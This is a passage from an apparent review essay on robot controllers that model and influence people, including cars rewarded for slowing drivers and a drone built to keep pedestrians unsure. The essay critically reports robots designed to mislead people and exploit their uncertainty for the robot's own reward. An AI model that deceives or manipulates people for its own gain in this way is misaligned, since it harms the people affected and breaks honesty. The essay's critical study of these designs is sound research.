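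In Karabag and colleagues' driving simulator, the car earned more with people when its strategy was less random, even though such strategies would have done worse if people had known exactly what the car was doing. Karabag and colleagues were mainly interested in situations without direct opposition, whereas in Sagheb and colleagues' study, the car gained what the driver lost. Whether unpredictability helps probably depends on how much the two sides' interests conflict.

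For the drone and BAIT's influence mode, the best explanation is that people yielded because they were unsure, since both controllers are designed to make people unsure. The full framework in the driving study has no entropy bonus, so people may have found it hard to predict only because it responded to changes in their own driving. A better control would replay, for each participant, the framework's choices for someone else. The car's behaviour would be just as varied but would not depend on how this participant was changing. If it slowed people down as much, the model of the person would have added nothing.

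### Rewarding a robot for making people yield

A more basic objection is to the robots' goals. In the driving study, the cars received more reward the slower the participant went, and the drone received more when people stopped for it. Sagheb and colleagues describe the car's purpose as keeping drivers at a safe speed, but its reward contains no speed limit, so slowing someone from 5 metres per second to 4 adds as much reward as slowing them from 35 to 34.

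They reply that influence is inevitable. A car that always yields teaches people to drive aggressively around it, and a car that repeatedly merges in front of people may also make them more aggressive. Ignoring these effects does not remove them, so they argue that designers need a model of long-term influence to control it.

This is a good argument for modelling influence, but it doesn't justify a particular reward. The same equations would work if the robot were also rewarded for the person's progress, and they could then help it avoid making drivers angry or careless. But the framework defines influence only by whether a change in the person's behaviour benefits the robot, and it doesn't require a designer to include the person's interests.

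Mun and colleagues defend influencing people as protection against exploitation, for example by drivers who refuse to let a hesitant car merge. They limit this influence by requiring every plan to meet a safety condition and by giving weight to trust. But a driver already in the lane often has priority over a car trying to enter it, and keeping one's place is not exploitation. Cooper and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having their car penalise only people who had broken a right-of-way rule.

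Keeping people unsure also raises the problem of deception. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* says that robots may "mislead" people so that they cannot fully anticipate what the robot will do. The drone does this by making people wonder whether it is trying to avoid hitting them. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) argues that a robot that conceals its real dangers denies people the information they need to consent to the interaction. The drone instead conceals that it is trying to avoid a collision, but people still have to decide without that information. The participants had at least agreed to take part in an experiment, while other drivers on a public road have not and can't easily opt out.

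How serious a loss of autonomy is may depend on how long the person interacts with the robot. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on social robots, describes the loss as potentially reversible in short interactions, but says long contact can lead to dependence that goes unnoticed. It isn't clear whether this applies to traffic, where people meet a robot for a few seconds at a time. If it does, experiments as short as these would miss the worst effects.

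### What nobody has tested yet

The driving study ran thirty merges back to back. This is a reasonable test of whether people can learn how a car behaves, but it leaves them no time to forget, hear about other people's experiences or gradually become more irritated. *Long-term interactions with social robots*, a review of 120 studies by Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, counted contact as long-term only if the same people met the robot in more than three sessions, on at least three consecutive days. Neither the studies by Sagheb and colleagues nor the BAIT study reports sessions spread over days. Drivers who give way for half an hour in a simulator may not keep doing so over a year of daily driving.

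Every test also paired one robot with one person. Sagheb and colleagues say they don't know how the method will scale to several people, or which simplifications would then be appropriate. Adding people would make the computation harder, and drivers can also watch how the car treats others. A merge ahead of one driver may change how the next one responds, and a car that keeps one driver unsure of what it will do may confuse other drivers too.

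No user study of these controllers involved a task in which the person and the robot shared a goal. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) suggests that the results could be different for such tasks. In its setting, the person and the robot share one objective, but the person is unsure about some hidden property of the robot. Withholding information was the better strategy when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly, and people did earn more with such a robot in short interactions. Over many encounters with someone who learns quickly, a robot that is easy to read should do better. In that case, a robot arm that kept a co-worker guessing about where it would put the next part might slow both of them down.
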